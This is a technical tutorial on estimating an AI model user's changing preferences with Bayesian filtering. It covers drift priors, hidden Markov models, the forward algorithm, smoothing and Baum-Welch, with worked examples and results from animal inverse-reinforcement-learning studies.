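# Tracking a person's changing preferences with Bayesian filters

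## The problem: learning what someone wants while it changes

An AI assistant that serves the same person for weeks learns most of what it needs from their behaviour: which of two answers they pick, which drafts they correct, and which suggestions they ignore. Preference learning is the study of how to estimate what a person wants from such behaviour. Much of the field treats what the person wants as fixed, so each new observation refines the same estimate. But people change their minds, and an estimate that pools all their past behaviour may fit last month's preferences better than today's.

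Bayesian filtering is a family of statistical methods for estimating a changing quantity that can't be observed directly. A Bayesian filter keeps a probability distribution over the quantity's current value and updates it each time evidence arrives. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) applies these methods to competitive sport, where a player's skill is the hidden quantity and match results are the noisy evidence. Most of the same mathematics applies when the hidden quantity is a user's preference and the evidence is the user's choices.

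Robotics researchers met the problem early, because a robot that misses a change of goal gets in the way. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) describe a mason and a robot laying bricks when a rainstorm drives the crew indoors to hang drywall. The mason wears hearing protection and cannot explain the change, so the robot has to infer the new goal when the mason reaches for screws. They note that most earlier work on inferring goals assumes the goal stays fixed. Chat assistants face the same difficulty. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) tests a tutoring assistant on 500 lesson openings in which the student's preferred style changes between the second and the seventh turn.

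### The running example

A user asks an assistant a long series of questions. Each time, the assistant shows two answers, one concise and one detailed, and the user picks one. At any moment the user prefers one of the two styles, and 80% of picks match the current preference. The other 20% go against it because the user was in a hurry or misread something, or because the other answer was better that time. The preference occasionally flips, and the assistant sees only the picks.

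It matters that all the questions are of one kind, because a person's preferences can depend on the topic. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), whose system *HyperTrace* personalises chatbot replies, point out that the same user may want direct answers about code and broader answers to open-ended questions. A tracker that ignored the topic would wrongly register a change in preferences whenever the topic changed.

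The *reward parameter*, θ, represents what a person currently wants. Here it is a label with two values, "concise" and "detailed", but in a richer model it could be a list of weights on length, formality and caution. Its value at step t is θ_t, and *drift* is any change in it over time, gradual or abrupt. The assistant's *belief*, b_t(θ), is its probability distribution over the current reward parameter after observing the evidence from step t. A *filter* is a rule that updates the belief at each step.

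### Assistance as a decision problem with a hidden part

The standard formal setting is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of step-by-step decisions in which part of the situation is hidden from the decision-maker. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) treats the user's goal as the hidden part and the user's actions as evidence about it. The goal changes only at the start of an episode. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the human a second player who shares the assistant's reward and may choose actions in order to teach. Only the human observes the reward parameter θ, which is defined as "static". Researchers now usually call such models assistance games.

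To let the preference move, give θ a time index and a law of motion. The problem then has these parts:

- a hidden state θ_t, alongside a visible state s_t (in the example, the question just asked);
- an assistant action a_t, here the choice of which answer to put first, on the assumption that the order does not sway the pick;
- a transition rule p(θ_t | θ_{t−1}), the probability of each preference now, given the preference one step ago;
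- an observation y_t, the user's pick, with probability P(y_t | s_t, θ_t);
- a reward R(s_t, a_t; θ_t), here 1 if the first answer has the style the user currently prefers and 0 if not.

The assistant's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, scored by the preference the user holds at each step.

The problem is manageable because the best policy in a POMDP needs only the current belief about the hidden state, not the raw history. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their game with a fixed θ. When θ moves, the general result still applies, provided that the user's behaviour is a fixed function of the visible state and the current preference. An assistant can therefore track the preference separately from deciding what to do about it. Fern and colleagues show that choosing the best assistance is PSPACE-complete even when the environment is deterministic,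 and no efficient general algorithm is known for problems in that class. Tracking the preference often takes little computation, and a good belief is useful even to an assistant that plans crudely.

The transition rule above assumes that the assistant's actions don't affect how the person's preferences change, as do most methods for tracking preferences. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption explicitly for a factory robot, where the human leads and sets goals independently of what the robot does. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the preference change in every round but requires the whole sequence to be fixed before play begins. It also proves that learning has fundamental limits when preferences can react to earlier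 rounds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces dynamic-reward models, which drop the assumption and let the assistant's actions change θ.

### Turning a choice into evidence

A filter needs the probability of each possible choice under each possible preference. If people always chose what they liked best, a single slip would rule out the true preference for good. The usual remedy is the *noisily rational* (or Boltzmann-rational) model, in which better options are more likely but never certain:

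P(y | θ) = exp(β · r_θ(y)) / Σ_{y′} exp(β · r_θ(y′))

Here r_θ(y) is the reward of option y to a person with reward parameter θ, and the sum runs over every option the person could have chosen. β sets how strongly reward governs choice. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best option. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that one formula of this kind can cover many types of feedback, including corrections and comparisons, once the modeller specifies the options the person was implicitly choosing from.

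With two options on the table and β absorbed into the scale of the rewards, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also underlies much of the work on rating players:

P(A over B | θ) = exp(r_θ(A)) / (exp(r_θ(A)) + exp(r_θ(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_θ(A) − r_θ(B))))

The probability of a choice depends only on the difference in reward between the options. In the running example, the preferred style's reward is higher by ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which gives a probability of 4/5, the 80% match rate.

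How far a choice shifts belief between two preferences depends on the ratio of the probabilities they give to that choice. A concise pick has probability 0.8 if the user prefers concise answers and 0.2 if not, so it multiplies the odds on "concise" by 4. A choice that is equally likely under both preferences leaves the odds unchanged, however rational the person is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human and a robot build one of two block shapes. One placement is the only good move for the first shape and one of two equally good moves for the second, so even a perfectly rational builder can at most double the robot's odds on the first shape with that move. If the human wants the first shape but the robot starts with more than two-thirds of its belief on the second, the robot builds the wrong one, and neither of the human's available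 moves will stop it. The paper's remedy is to have the robot read moves as deliberate signals, which changes the evidence model but not the rule for updating the belief.

### Predict, then update

If y_{1:t} is all the evidence up to step t, the belief is b_t(θ) = P(θ_t = θ | y_{1:t}). We can compute b_t from the previous belief, b_{t−1}, if we assume that the preference θ_t depends on the past only through θ_{t−1}, and that the pick at step t depends on the past only through θ_t.

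*Predict.* Before the new pick arrives, the user may already have changed. The probability of preference θ now is the sum, over every preference θ′ the user might have had a moment ago, of the chance of having been at θ′ and moved to θ:

b⁻_t(θ) = Σ_{θ′} p(θ_t = θ | θ_{t−1} = θ′) · b_{t−1}(θ′)

*Update.* Bayes' rule then multiplies each preference's predicted probability by the likelihood of the observed pick, and divides by the total so that the probabilities again sum to 1:

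b_t(θ) = P(y_t | θ) · b⁻_t(θ) / Σ_{θ′} P(y_t | θ′) · b⁻_t(θ′)

The transition rule in the first formula is the filter's *drift prior*, its assumption about how often, how far and in what way the reward parameter moves. If θ is continuous, an integral replaces the sum.

Suppose the probability that the user prefers concise answers is 90%, and the drift prior gives a 5% chance per step of switching either way. The predict step lowers the probability to 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%. The user then picks a detailed answer. Multiplying each preference's probability by the likelihood of that pick gives 0.2 × 0.86 = 0.172 for concise and 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.112 for detailed, which normalises to 61% for concise. Without the predict step, the same pick would have left 69%.

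Duffield and colleagues call the two steps *propagate* and *assimilate*, and note that the first can run without any evidence. If the user in the example goes quiet for ten steps, ten predict steps lower the 90% to about 64%, which is reasonable for someone who has been away. HyperTrace, one of the systems built without drift, instead skips greetings and other uninformative turns and carries its belief forward unchanged. That is correct only if the preference could not have changed in the meantime.

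Later methods differ mainly in how they fill in these two formulas. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) sorts many of them by three choices: the likelihood, an extra variable that records what kind of change has happened (such as the time since the last abrupt change), and the prior on the parameters given that variable. A filter usually has to approximate, because exact computation is possible in few cases. Duffield and colleagues name two: models with a moderate number of discrete states, and models in which everything is linear and Gaussian.

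### The static case

A *static filter* has a drift prior under which the reward parameter never changes. The predict step then does nothing, and the belief is the starting belief multiplied by the likelihood of every observation so far. Static filters are still common. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) multiplies the previous belief about the target by the likelihoods of an operator's hand commands and gaze, and *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) does much the same with cursor movements. Assuming a fixed parameter is probably harmless for a single reach towards a single object, but it is a problem over hundreds of conversations.

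In the running example, the odds on "concise" start even. Each concise pick multiplies them by 4 and each detailed pick divides them by 4, so the odds are 4 raised to the number of concise picks minus the number of detailed picks. A user might pick the concise answer 20 times in a row, then change their mind and pick the detailed one every time.

| Detailed picks after the 20 concise ones | Odds on "concise" | Belief in "concise" |
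|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1.1 trillion to 1 | above 99.9999999% |
| 10 | about 1 million to 1 | 99.9999% |
| 15 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 19 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 20 | even | 50% |
| 21 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

After 19 contrary picks in a row, the assistant still puts the concise answer first. This is the favourable case, because a user who now prefers detail still picks the concise answer one time in five. The concise answer's lead therefore shrinks by only 0.6 picks per step on average, and the odds take about 33 steps to become even. The delay also grows with the time the user held the old preference, so a preference held for 1,000 steps will take roughly another 1,000 to undo.

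The static filter applies Bayes' rule correctly, but it assumes that nothing changes, so it uses only the totals and ignores the order of the picks, which contains the evidence of a change. A user who preferred concise answers throughout would produce this exact sequence of 40 picks with probability 0.8²⁰ × 0.2²⁰. A user who switched after the twentieth pick would produce it with probability 0.8⁴⁰, which is about a trillion times higher. If the drift prior had given a switch at that point a one-in-a-million chance, the switch would now be about a million times more probable than a constant preference. The static filter gives the switch a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. Huang and colleagues warn of the same failure in collaborative robots, where the estimate settles before the person moves on to the next task.

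So old evidence has to lose weight, and the predict step reduces its weight by shifting some probability back to the other preferences before each new pick. Old evidence can still keep some of its weight. In the cooking tasks that Ghose and colleagues study, chopped vegetables can go in a stew or a salad, and their robot does better by working out which earlier actions still fit the new goal than by discounting them all equally.

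It is harder to say how fast the weight should go, because a change of mind and a run of stray picks look alike at first. Suppose a user who has consistently preferred concise answers picks three detailed ones in a row. If the user still prefers concise answers and picks a detailed one 20% of the time, the probability of this run is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the user switched just before the first of the three and now picks detailed answers 80% of the time, it is 0.8³, or 51%. If the prior chance of a switch at that point was 1%, the three picks raise it to 39%, so the user has probably not changed and the assistant should keep leading with concise answers. If the prior chance was 5%, it rises to 77%, and the assistant should lead with detailed answers instead. A filter that responds faster to real changes will also respond to more stray picks.

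## Choosing a model of how preferences move

The predict step needs a transition rule, which Bayes' rule doesn't supply. The designer has to choose one, using either what they know about the person or records of how earlier users changed. To help with this choice in the running example, let θ be the reward advantage of a concise answer over a detailed one. The user's two possible preferences are θ = 1.39 (concise) and θ = −1.39 (detailed), and θ = 0 means no preference.

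### Five drift priors

A *random walk* adds a small random change at every step:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} + ε_t, with ε_t ~ N(0, Q)

N(0, Q) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance Q, the process noise. This prior suits a preference that shifts gradually and has no usual level to return to, such as someone's taste in tone over several years.

A *mean-reverting process* also takes random steps, but pulls the preference back towards a usual level μ:

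θ_t = μ + φ(θ_{t−1} − μ) + ε_t, with 0 < φ < 1

φ is the fraction of any departure from μ that remains one step later. This model fits a user who normally likes short answers but wants more detail for the few weeks before an exam.

Some people alternate among a few *recurring types*. The rule is then a table of probabilities:

P(θ_t = j | θ_{t−1} = i) = A_ij

Each row of A sums to 1, so with two types and a switch probability h in both directions, the user keeps the current type with probability 1 − h. This is the drift prior of the running example, and it fits someone who wants concise answers when busy and detailed ones when not. Because the user returns to earlier types, what the assistant has learned about each type stays useful.

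An *abrupt reset* replaces the preference with a fresh value that owes nothing to the old one:

p(θ_t | θ_{t−1}) = (1 − H) · δ(θ_t − θ_{t−1}) + H · p₀(θ_t)

H is the hazard rate, the probability that the preference is replaced at a given step. δ puts all its probability on "no change", and p₀ is the distribution from which a new preference is drawn. Such a replacement can happen when a new colleague takes over a shared account. Filters for these abrupt changes often track the run length, the time since the last change, as well as the preference.

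Finally, *only some dimensions* may change. If θ is a list of weights, each weight i can have its own process noise q_i:

θ_{t,i} = θ_{t−1,i} + ε_{t,i}, with ε_{t,i} ~ N(0, q_i)

Setting q_i = 0 models weight i as constant. A user's preference for length might vary with their workload while their preference for caution in medical answers stays the same. If a filter used one q for both, a value large enough to track length would also make it discount earlier evidence about caution.

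### What happens to the belief when no evidence arrives

The differences between the priors are easiest to see when the user makes no picks and only the predict step runs. The table gives the variance of θ after n such steps, starting from certainty that θ = 1.39, with Q = 0.01, φ = 0.99 and h = H = 0.01. The two recurring types have θ = ±1.39, and fresh preferences have mean 0 and variance V = 2.

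| Drift prior | Variance after n steps | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | nQ | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| Mean-reverting | Q(1 − φ²ⁿ)/(1 − φ²) | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Two recurring types | 1.39² · (1 − (1 − 2h)²ⁿ) | 0.64 | 1.89 | 1.92 |
| Abrupt reset | wV + w(1 − w) · 1.39², where w = 1 − (1 − H)ⁿ | 0.36 | 1.71 | 2.00 |
| A weight held still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The random walk's variance grows without limit, so its predictions become implausible over a long absence. After 10,000 steps without an observation, it implies a 65% chance that the user now picks the same style at least 99% of the time. Under the mean-reverting model, the variance levels off and the expected value drifts back to μ, halving its distance from μ about every 69 steps. With recurring types, the belief approaches the long-run mix of types, which is even when the switch probabilities are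 equal. If the user leaves "concise" with probability 2% per step and "detailed" with probability 6%, the long-run mix is 75% concise.

Variance doesn't capture everything that matters to an assistant. After ten steps without an observation, the random walk implies that the preference has almost certainly moved, but only slightly. The reset prior gives a 90% chance that it hasn't moved at all and a 10% chance that it could now be anything. The assistant can carry on as before under the random walk, but under the reset prior it might reasonably ask the person whether their preference has changed.

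### Do preferences slide or switch?

The best-developed evidence on whether preferences change smoothly or abruptly comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Much of this evidence is based on one set of recordings, in which two groups of ten mice moved freely in the dark through a 127-node labyrinth for seven hours. One group was thirsty and could find water at one end node.

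Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume smooth change. Their method, DIRL, describes the reward at location s as a weighted sum of a few "goal maps", and each weight follows a random walk:

r_t(s) = Σ_k α_{k,t} · u_k(s), with α_{k,t} = α_{k,t−1} + ε_k and ε_k ~ N(0, σ_k²)

The map u_k gives the reward of every location under goal k, and α_{k,t} is that goal's weight at time t. The formula allows a separate variance for each goal, so some goals could drift faster than others, but the team set all the variances equal. They fitted the model to 200 trajectories from the thirsty mice and 207 from the others, holding out a fifth of each set. For the thirsty mice they recovered a "water" map and a "home" map, with home overtaking water after about six seconds. DIRL predicted the held-out trajectories far better than two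 methods with a fixed reward. This is good evidence that the rewards changed over time, but a comparison with fixed-reward methods can't test whether they changed smoothly.

In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) tested a model in which preferences switch abruptly. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), gives the animal K reward functions, or intentions, and a Markov chain that switches between them. On the same 200 and 207 trajectories, HIQL predicted held-out behaviour better than DIRL in both groups. It also did better on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters. The thirsty mice had a "thirsty" and a "tired" intention, and moved from thirsty to tired more readily than back. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a step function describes changes of intention better than a smooth curve.

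Part of HIQL's advantage probably has other causes. It uses a different method to solve for the rewards, and in a simulated grid it beat DIRL even when both had a single fixed reward. DIRL also fits one time course of weights to all the trajectories, while HIQL infers the timing of switches separately for each. If mice switch abruptly but at different moments, a shared time course will make the switches look gradual. A fairer comparison would have used a smooth model with separate weights for each trajectory.

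Even so, two of the three researchers who developed DIRL have since adopted a switching model. In *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Jha, Geadah and Pillow (2024) report that DIRL's fitted rewards showed discrete switches even though the model assumed continuous change. This is some evidence for switching, because a random-walk prior favors gradual change. They fitted a Markov-switching model to each of the ten thirsty mice separately, using about 15,000 moves per animal, and found that three reward maps were typically enough.

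Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) argue for continuity instead in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*. They describe a mouse's posture, sampled 30 times a second, as a blend of movement patterns whose weights follow a random walk. The blend matched human labels of the behaviour better than a hidden Markov model that assigned one label at a time. But this is evidence about movement, and a mouse can turn and groom at once. For the labyrinth, the same team first divided the trajectories into water seeking, home seeking and exploration. A mouse's goals may well switch even if its movements blend.

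### Switches that depend on history

In a Markov chain with fixed probabilities, the chance of switching depends only on the user's current type. A user who has wanted concise answers for 500 steps is as likely to switch as one who started wanting them a moment ago. With thirst and fatigue, the chance of a change depends on how long the current state has lasted, and the same is presumably true of impatience with long answers.

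One remedy is to let the switch probability depend on the visible situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces P(z_{t+1} | z_t), where z is the current intention, with P(z_{t+1} | z_t, s_t), where s_t is the animal's location. A mouse that has just drunk and is still beside the water is likely to want something else next. The paper's model, SWIRL, can also make rewards depend on the last few locations, but this quickly increases the number of states. Remembering two locations in the labyrinth raises it from 127 to 16,129. For an assistant, the visible situation might be the start of a new project or the length of the session.

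*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) instead uses a small recurrent neural network, PRISM, to summarise the history. At each step, the network outputs a probability for each intention, and the usual update step uses these probabilities in place of the predicted belief.

The first test of PRISM used 1,024 simulated trajectories in which an agent grew frustrated. Every collision with a barrier raised the agent's chance of giving up by 15 percentage points, to a maximum of 90%. PRISM recovered the agent's values more accurately than HIQL, with errors of 2.40 against 2.51 while the agent pursued its goal and 5.60 against 6.12 once it had given up. The gain is modest for a test designed so that a memoryless chain would do poorly. A model with a single fixed reward had a lower error than both while the agent pursued its goal (2.06), but a higher one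 once it had given up (6.74).

On the data from thirsty mice, now cut into 238 trajectories of 500 steps, PRISM's held-out log-likelihood was −0.65, against −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are averages per move in natural logarithms, PRISM typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of 52%, and SWIRL 48%. But the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step, so the score may partly reflect information about the move being predicted. PRISM was not compared with HIQL in the labyrinth, so the result doesn't show how much adding memory to a plain Markov chain helps on real behaviour.

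PRISM also can't run live because it works on complete recordings. Sheng and colleagues say that real-time use would need an explicit transition prior. HIQL fits its intentions using both earlier and later evidence, but an assistant has only past evidence. Such models are more useful for studying logs and choosing a drift prior than for tracking a user directly.

### How far the animal evidence carries

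All the labyrinth results come from the same 20 mice. Their goals changed within seconds or minutes for bodily reasons, and the water stayed in one place. A preference about writing may last for months and change because of a new job or an annoying answer. A designer therefore can't take a switch probability from the mouse results, which are also only weak grounds for expecting people to switch abruptly. However, Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that humans also alternate between discrete strategies when making decisions.

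But people can change strategy without changing what they want. Zhu and colleagues also studied nine mice that chose repeatedly between two water spouts, a task closer to the running example. They found three intentions: exploiting the better spout (86% correct choices), responding half-heartedly (64%) and exploring (56%). The mice presumably wanted water throughout. An assistant could similarly record a new preference when a user picks carelessly for an afternoon and only the observation noise has risen.

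PRISM's only human dataset has a similar problem. It records people steering a robot arm, and the model divided the steering into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. These are stages of a single task, and a person can go through all of them without their preferences changing.

### Letting the data choose the smoothness

A designer with enough records can compare several drift priors instead of arguing from mice. Maystre, Kristof and Grossglauser (2019), in *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics*, do this for comparisons between two options, where the outcome depends on the difference between two hidden scores. Each score follows a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over whole curves. Its covariance function k(t, t′) sets how strongly the values at times t and t′ go together, and therefore what kinds of curve are likely:

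- a constant covariance describes a score that never moves;
- k(t, t′) = σ² · min(t, t′) gives a random walk;
- k(t, t′) = σ² · exp(−|t − t′|/ℓ) gives mean reversion over a timescale ℓ;
- a linear covariance gives a steady trend, as with a beginner who needs less explanation every month.

Adding covariance functions combines their behaviour, so a constant function plus a mean-reverting one gives a score that fluctuates around its own long-run level. The method picks the combination with the highest *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the observed outcomes averaged over every curve the prior allows. This discourages needless flexibility, because a prior that allows many kinds of curve gives less probability to each.

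Maystre and colleagues tried this on sports results, using the first 70% of matches to choose the dynamics and the rest to test them. The scores below are average log losses, so lower is better. TrueSkill is a rating system that assumes a random walk.

| Sport | No drift | TrueSkill | Chosen dynamics | What the data chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0.581 | 0.563 | 0.552 | trend plus random walk |
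| Basketball | 0.692 | 0.634 | 0.630 | fixed level plus mean reversion |
| Football | 0.929 | 0.937 | 0.926 | fixed level plus mean reversion |
| Chess, 1950–1980 | 1.030 | 1.030 | 1.026 | fixed level plus random walk |

In basketball, a model that ignored drift did hardly better than tossing a coin, which scores 0.693. In football, TrueSkill did worse than a model that assumed no drift. TrueSkill also makes only one pass over the data, so its drift prior may not fully explain the result.

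The method applies to preferences with little change. In the running example, the score difference is θ itself. All of these covariance functions convert exactly into step-by-step transition rules, so whichever one is selected can be used directly in a filter. They also work in clock time, with a random walk's variance growing in proportion to the gap between observations. This suits a user who asks ten questions in an hour and then none for a month.

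The smallest of these sports datasets has about 19,000 matches, while one user may supply only a few hundred picks, so a designer would have to pool many users to choose the dynamics. The method's only prior that allows abrupt changes is piecewise constant, and it needs the times of those changes in advance, such as the ends of seasons. A designer can compare smooth priors with switching ones by running a filter for each and checking which gives the higher probability to each next pick.

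### Why some structure is unavoidable

If the model assumes nothing about how the preference moves and lets it take any value at any step, the best-fitting history in the running example is a user who changes their mind whenever they pick a different style. That history gives every pick a probability of 0.8, the highest possible, but it doesn't help predict the next pick.

More data about each moment doesn't remove the problem. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who knows an agent's exact probability of every action in every state at every time. For a noisily rational agent that plans ahead, all the rewards that fit have the form

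r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γ · E[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

where π_t is the agent's policy, γ is its discount on future reward and s′ is the next state. The function ν can take any values before the final time, where it is zero, so infinitely many moving rewards explain the same behaviour. An agent that walks from A to B may like B or dislike A.

Shehab and colleagues address this by choosing the reward with the fewest switches, which they prove their algorithm finds in polynomial time. The algorithm starts at the final step and extends an interval backwards for as long as one constant reward can explain all the behaviour in it. When no constant reward can, it records a switch and starts a new interval. Making each interval as long as possible never adds a switch later, because any reward that explains an interval also explains every part of it.

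The method needs a lot of data when the observer has to estimate the policy from behaviour. In simulations with five true switches over 50 steps, it found all five from 8 million trajectories, 3.5 on average from 1 million, and about one from 200,000. It errs towards finding too few switches, which is sensible when evidence is limited, but an assistant could not collect even 200,000 trajectories of the same 50 steps from one user.

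A switching prior also favors simple histories, but less strictly, since it makes each extra switch improbable rather than impossible. At h = 1%, a switch is still less likely than not after the three contrary picks in the earlier example, but a fourth would make it more likely than not.

### From the setting to a drift prior

| What the designer knows | Drift prior to start with |
|---|---|
| The preference shifts gradually and has no usual level | Random walk, with a cap on the variance if users may be away for long |
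| The person departs from a usual level and returns to it | Mean-reverting process |
| The person alternates among a few familiar preferences | Switching among recurring types, with unequal switch probabilities if some types last longer |
| Changes are rare, and the old preference says nothing about the new one | Abrupt reset |
| Some weights change and others hold steady | Separate process noise for each weight, at or near zero for the steady ones |
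| Visible events or long spells tend to come before a change | Switch probability that depends on the event or on the time since the last switch |
| Gaps between conversations vary widely | Any of the above, with rates per day instead of per pick |
| Many users' records exist, but no clear expectation | Several priors, compared by how well each predicts later picks |

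## Tracking a few preference types with a hidden Markov model

When a person alternates among a few familiar preferences, an assistant can compute its belief exactly using a *hidden Markov model*. In this model, the person's current preference, or type, is hidden and follows a Markov chain, and the visible evidence depends only on the current type.

### The forward algorithm

With K types, the designer supplies a starting belief b_0(i), a likelihood P(y | i) for every possible pick, and the table of probabilities A_ij, known as the *transition matrix*. The *forward algorithm* is the familiar predict and update steps, applied to this list for each new pick y_t:

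b⁻_t(j) = Σ_i b_{t−1}(i) · A_ij

b_t(j) = P(y_t | j) · b⁻_t(j) / c_t

The divisor c_t is the sum of the numerators over all K types. It is also the filter's predicted probability of this pick, given the earlier picks. The product of all the c_t is the probability of the whole record under the model, which a designer can use to compare drift priors.

With two types, a user has 2⁴⁰ possible histories over 40 picks, more than a trillion. The algorithm sums over all of them without listing them, because histories that end in the same type have the same probabilities for what comes next. The predict step takes K² multiplications for K types, so two types need four. Duffield and colleagues give the same K² scaling for filtering a skill with discrete levels. Of the six rating methods they compare, only the discrete filter has no source of error beyond treating the players as independent.

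The computation in each predict step grows with the square of the number of types, which matters when a preference has several parts. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 types, and each predict step then takes about a million multiplications. The method therefore suits a short list of types.

### The two-type example in full

Let p be the belief that the user currently prefers concise answers, and let h be the switch probability in both directions. The predict step is

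p⁻ = (1 − h) · p + h · (1 − p)

and a concise pick changes this to

p = 0.8p⁻ / (0.8p⁻ + 0.2(1 − p⁻))

For a detailed pick, the 0.8 and the 0.2 change places.

Take h = 0.05 and an even starting belief. If the user picks the concise answer every time, the belief climbs to 80%, 93.1%, 96.9%, 97.9% and 98.2%, then levels off at 98.3%. From there the next step goes as follows:

- Predict: 0.95 × 0.9828 + 0.05 × 0.0172 = 0.9345.
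- Update: 0.8 × 0.9345 = 0.7476 for concise and 0.2 × 0.0655 = 0.0131 for detailed, so p = 0.7476 / 0.7607 = 0.9828.

The belief is back where it started, because the predict step cuts the odds from 57 to 1 to about 14 to 1, a factor of four, and a concise pick multiplies them by exactly four. Below this ceiling, the pick raises the odds by more than the predict step lowers them, and above it the reverse is true. The ceiling exists because the user may have switched since the last pick, however sure the assistant was then, and one 80% reliable pick is only limited evidence against a switch. For any h, the ceiling is the positive root of 3(1 − 2h)p² − (3 − 11h)p − 4h = 0.

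Now the user starts picking detailed answers:

- First detailed pick: the predicted belief is again 0.9345. The update gives 0.2 × 0.9345 = 0.1869 for concise and 0.8 × 0.0655 = 0.0524 for detailed, so p = 78.1%.
- Second detailed pick: the predict step gives 0.95 × 0.781 + 0.05 × 0.219 = 0.7529. The update gives 0.1506 for concise and 0.1977 for detailed, so p = 43.2%.

After a user has picked concise answers 20 times, or 2,000 times, two picks of the other kind are enough to change which answer the assistant puts first. The static filter needed 21 such picks after a run of 20 concise ones.

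| Switch probability h | Average stay in one type | Ceiling on the belief | Detailed picks needed to go below one half | Belief in "concise" after them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 0.9997 | 5 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.997 | 3 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 20 steps | 0.983 | 2 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 5 steps | 0.925 | 1 | 0.44 |

In the row for h = 0.01, the probability that the user now prefers detail is 51%. In the earlier example, three detailed picks raised a 1% chance of a switch to only 39%, because that calculation allowed a switch only just before the first of the three. The filter's figure is higher because it also counts switches a little earlier or later.

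At h = 0.2, a single stray pick reverses the belief. The predict step limits the probability of either type to 1 − h = 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and one contrary pick divides those odds by four. The assistant therefore always leads with the style the user picked last, and earlier picks affect only how confident it is. With a user who never changes, it would lead with the wrong style one time in five. The assistant follows the last pick in this way whenever h is at least as large as the chance of a stray pick.

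### Filtering now, smoothing in hindsight

The forward algorithm estimates the user's type at step t from the picks up to step t. *Smoothing* estimates it from the whole record, including what came afterwards. It starts at the last step T, where the smoothed belief s_T equals b_T, and works backwards:

s_t(i) = b_t(i) · Σ_j A_ij · s_{t+1}(j) / b⁻_{t+1}(j)

The ratio compares what the later picks imply about the next type with what the filter predicted at the time. If the later picks make "detailed" more likely than predicted, the formula raises the weight of the types that tend to be followed by "detailed".

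At h = 0.05, the first detailed pick after a long concise run left the belief in "concise" at 78%. If the next three picks are also detailed, the smoothed belief for that same moment falls to 23%, so the user's preference had probably already changed. If the next three are concise, it rises to 98%, so the detailed pick almost certainly didn't reflect a change in preference.

Smoothing a log can help show what was happening when users changed their minds. But when a designer tests a filter against smoothed labels, those labels draw on picks the filter did not yet have.

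### Learning the types from records

So far we have assumed that the designer knows that picks are 80% reliable and that the user switches with probability h. The *Baum-Welch algorithm* estimates both probabilities from recorded picks. It is a form of *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between guessing the hidden quantities and re-estimating the model from those guesses.

The expectation step runs the smoother with the current guess at the model. This gives s_t(i), the probability that the user was of type i at step t, and also the probability of each move:

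s_t(i, j) = b_t(i) · A_ij · s_{t+1}(j) / b⁻_{t+1}(j)

The maximisation step treats these probabilities as fractional counts:

new A_ij = Σ_t s_t(i, j) / Σ_t s_t(i)

new P(y | i) = Σ_{t: y_t = y} s_t(i) / Σ_t s_t(i)

The sums in the first formula stop one step before the end of the record, since the last step has no move after it. Suppose the smoother assigns about 600 of 1,000 steps to "concise", with 12 moves from there to "detailed". The new probability of switching out of "concise" is 12/600, or 2%. If concise picks account for 480 of the 600, the new reliability is 80%. The algorithm repeats the smoothing and re-estimation until the estimates barely change.

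When the steps are exact, no round lowers the probability of the record, but the process can stop at a local maximum, so it is worth running from several starting points. Duffield and colleagues point out that the guarantee fails when the smoothing is approximate, as it is in their rating models. The labels are also arbitrary, because swapping the two types throughout the model leaves the probability of the record unchanged. The designer has to name the types afterwards, for instance by calling the one with more concise picks "concise".

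The types can be told apart because picks of one style come in runs. If a concise pick counts as +1 and a detailed one as −1, the average product of two picks n steps apart is 0.36 × (1 − 2h)ⁿ for the two-type user. The factor 0.36 is (0.8 − 0.2)², which depends on how reliable the picks are, and h sets the rate of decay, so both reliability and h can be estimated from a long record. At h = 0.5 the average product is zero, and a user who changes their mind that often can't be distinguished from someone who picks by tossing a coin.

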